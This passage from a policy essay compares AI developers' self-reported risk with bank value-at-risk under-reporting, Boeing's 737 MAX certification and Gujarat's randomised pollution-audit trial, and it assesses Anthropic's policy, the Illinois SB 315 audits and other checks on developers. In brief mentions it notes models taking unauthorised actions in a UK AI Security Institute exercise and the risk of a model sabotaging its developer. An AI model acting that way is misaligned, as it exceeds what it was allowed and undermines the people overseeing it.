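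The timing fits a company loosening a rule as the rule begins to constrain it. Anthropic expected to reach the higher thresholds soon, and it removed its most expensive obligation. But it also explained its reasons at length, kept its existing safeguards and began to publish risk reports. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment to change the rule would have sent a worse signal to other companies. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and feared that under the old rule Anthropic would have used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk.

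Whatever Anthropic's motives were, a voluntary policy describes what a company currently intends to do, and the company can change it before its demanding commitments take effect. SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because a developer can still replace a commitment if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Large banks have had a strong financial reason to understate their own risk, and economists have measured how they responded. Under the international Basel rules, a bank uses its own model to estimate how much its traders might lose. If the estimate is higher, the bank must hold more equity capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Raising this money is expensive, especially for a bank in trouble.

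*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. It used the banks' reported value-at-risk, defined here as the loss a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should exceed its reported figure about 0.63 times a quarter. This applies to both cautious and reckless banks, because a bank that takes larger risks should report a larger figure.

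Over the whole period the banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, which looks honest. The average hid large changes over time:

| Period | Average breaches per bank each quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |

A financial crisis can surprise even an honest bank, so Begley and colleagues tested whether breaches were more common when banks had a stronger incentive to cheat. They compared each bank with its own usual record and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number of breaches.

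Banks that were losing money may also have had worse models. To separate this explanation from the incentive one, the study compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. Supervisors scrutinize a bank more closely if it has five or more breaches in a year. A bank just below the threshold has a strong reason to stay there, while a bank just above it is already under closer scrutiny and has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This supports the incentive explanation, as long as the quality of banks' models doesn't also change sharply at the threshold.

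Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a more direct comparison in Germany. From 2007, large banks could set the capital they held against a loan using their own estimates of the borrower's chance of default. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans, so the change happened gradually. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year, while only one bank's estimate affected the capital it had to hold.

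When two banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default within a year, the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where a new system used it to set the bank's capital requirement. If the rules had used actual default rates instead, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under that system, an increase of 76 per cent. The banks charged interest rates on these loans that were at least as high as on their other loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

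Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system, so banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. The estimates were least accurate for loans made after the reform, which suggests that the new incentives gradually made the models worse. If AI companies behaved in the same way, investigators might never find a falsified test, only a long series of defensible choices that mostly lowered the rating.

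The comparison between lending and AI is weakest when estimates have to be checked against outcomes. A bank learns every evening whether it lost more than it predicted, and a lender usually learns within a year whether a borrower defaulted. AI catastrophes are too rare to test estimates this way. The German method is more promising because it needs only two estimates of the same quantity. For example, a developer and a government institute could each estimate how often a model would succeed at a set of dangerous tasks, before either knew which score would trigger stricter safeguards. If the developer's estimates changed once it knew that score, the change would show the effect of the incentive.

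Banks under-reported their risk even though supervisors approved their models and penalised repeated breaches. Most AI developers face neither check, so they may under-report more than banks did. But AI companies have no capital charge to avoid, and the strength of their incentive to under-report depends on what a high risk rating would force them to do.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, lets manufacturers do part of the work of certifying their own planes. Boeing employees did some of this work for the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

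Boeing had relevant evidence and didn't pass it on to the FAA. MCAS was software that could push the plane's nose down. The House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, a condition the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. The committee also found several cases in which Boeing employees authorized to work on the FAA's behalf failed to alert the agency to possible problems.

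Better information would not have been enough, because FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the report, as quoted by Axios. The plane also met the formal requirements, but the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called it "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

The Boeing case shows how delegation can fail but not how often. Congress investigated it because it ended in disaster, and aircraft makers have certified many parts that caused no accidents. The comparison also makes AI regulation look stricter than it is, because Boeing needed the FAA's approval before it could sell the plane, while SB 53 doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

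### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a possible remedy. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The system's rules included many safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the certificate of anyone who filed a false report. Even so, the regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely used them. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

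Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
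- independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more than the least accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance.

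Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This helps to rule out the possibility that the new system attracted more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

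The trial introduced all four parts together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone would do little if a factory could still bribe its auditor, and repeated readings would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

AI auditors would have a harder job than pollution auditors. Pollution has legal limits and standard instruments, and a second team could usually repeat a reading within a couple of weeks, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will sabotage its developer. The pollution regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, so the reports had consequences. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator took part in the study from the start. An AI experiment would need a similar partner.

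Still, the Gujarat trial offers an alternative to Anthropic's solution. Karnofsky wants to make honesty easier by reducing the consequences of a bad result. In the trial, a bad result still had serious consequences, but the factory no longer controlled the person who reported it. Anthropic's approach may produce franker reports, but it gives the public no guarantee that anyone will act on them.

### Who chooses the reviewer

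The table applies the lessons from Gujarat to the main proposals and practices for checking AI developers.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by invitation | The developer | Varies; some developers offer payment | What the developer agrees to share | The public, if the reviewer can publish |
| Required review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Not fixed in its announcement | A full or nearly full risk report | The public |
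| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The state; the public gets a summary and a redacted report |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | The models and information it can obtain | Officials, and the public if the government publishes |
| Whistleblowing | Nobody; an employee comes forward | Nobody | What the employee sees at work | Company managers or the authorities |

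#### Review by invitation

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a reviewer who depends on a company's invitation can still publish serious criticism. But the company decides whether to invite anyone, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be less critical.

Anthropic's policy also requires external review, but according to GovAI, only if a model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic decides whether the redactions are heavy enough to require review, and it appoints the reviewers, although it says they will have no major conflicts of interest. A separate yearly review covers whether the company has followed its main procedures.

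A newer idea is to place outside evaluators inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who see daily work could notice evidence that the company would not have thought to send them or would have preferred to leave out. Their value to the public will depend on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

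#### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's law to decide which developers must be audited. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees SB 315 as a possible shift from disclosure alone to disclosure with outside verification.

The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must assess the company's compliance and the internal controls it uses to comply. Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor must have access to unredacted versions of published documents. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, says the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the audit to the state's emergency management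 agency and attorney general.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, says the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent an open bribe, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year, which Duflo and her colleagues identified as a reason for false reports.

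Illinois could fix this cheaply by assigning auditors from a qualified list, charging developers a standard fee, and hiring a second team to repeat part of the work. If each finding had a 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, as in Gujarat, an auditor who falsified five findings would have a 67 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

The audit is also limited in scope. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. An auditor could find that a company had run every test it promised without having to decide whether a risk rating of "very low" was correct. The company would be compliant, as Boeing was. But a compliance audit could find that nobody had switched on a safeguard the company had promised to use, which would be a real improvement on waiting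 for the company to notice.

The audits should also reduce the penalty for candour, because every large developer will have to publish a summary.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could make auditing widespread sooner than the Illinois law would, but a company can abandon it as easily as Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment.

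#### Government testers and employees

A government institute has an advantage over a private auditor because it doesn't need a developer to hire it again. The UK AI Security Institute reported within days that models had taken unauthorised actions in one of its own exercises. But a government may want its country's companies to succeed, and the FAA's managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Publishing specialists' findings would make it harder for managers to overrule them quietly.

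Employees can reveal evidence that a company left out of its reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that covered employees in Illinois may use the attorney general's hotline, and that large developers must also keep an anonymous internal channel, as they must in California. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. This works only if an employee recognises a problem and is willing to report it. An OpenAI team, for example, did not escalate the warning signs it saw before the attack on Hugging Face.

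### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Outside review takes time from people who would otherwise be improving safeguards. Karnofsky warns that burdensome requirements with modest benefits encourage staff to satisfy the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose, and can turn people against safety work. These are good reasons to choose carefully what to audit, but weaker reasons to avoid auditing companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cheap audits in Gujarat also show that results can be unreliable when the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

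Companies also have legitimate secrets. A full account of a biological test could help an attacker, and a description of training methods could help a competitor. Every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. Illinois deals with this by giving the auditor the full documents and the public a redacted version. Similarly, METR read Anthropic's hidden passages and then said whether they affected its conclusions. The public can rely on such a reviewer if it trusts them, which makes the choice of reviewer even more important.

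The shortage of expertise is the most serious objection. Anthropic wants reviewers who know AI safety research deeply and have no major conflicts of interest, but few people meet both conditions. Many specialists have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or depend on one for access to its models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to prepare for the Illinois audits.

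According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that the company could help create them by committing to work with them, since new organisations need to know they will have customers. In Gujarat, the independent engineers who repeated the readings came from colleges that already audited other, more polluting plants, so they had the right skills and could never work for the factories they were checking. Universities and government laboratories could play a similar role for AI if they had enough computing power and staff who didn't expect to join a developer later.
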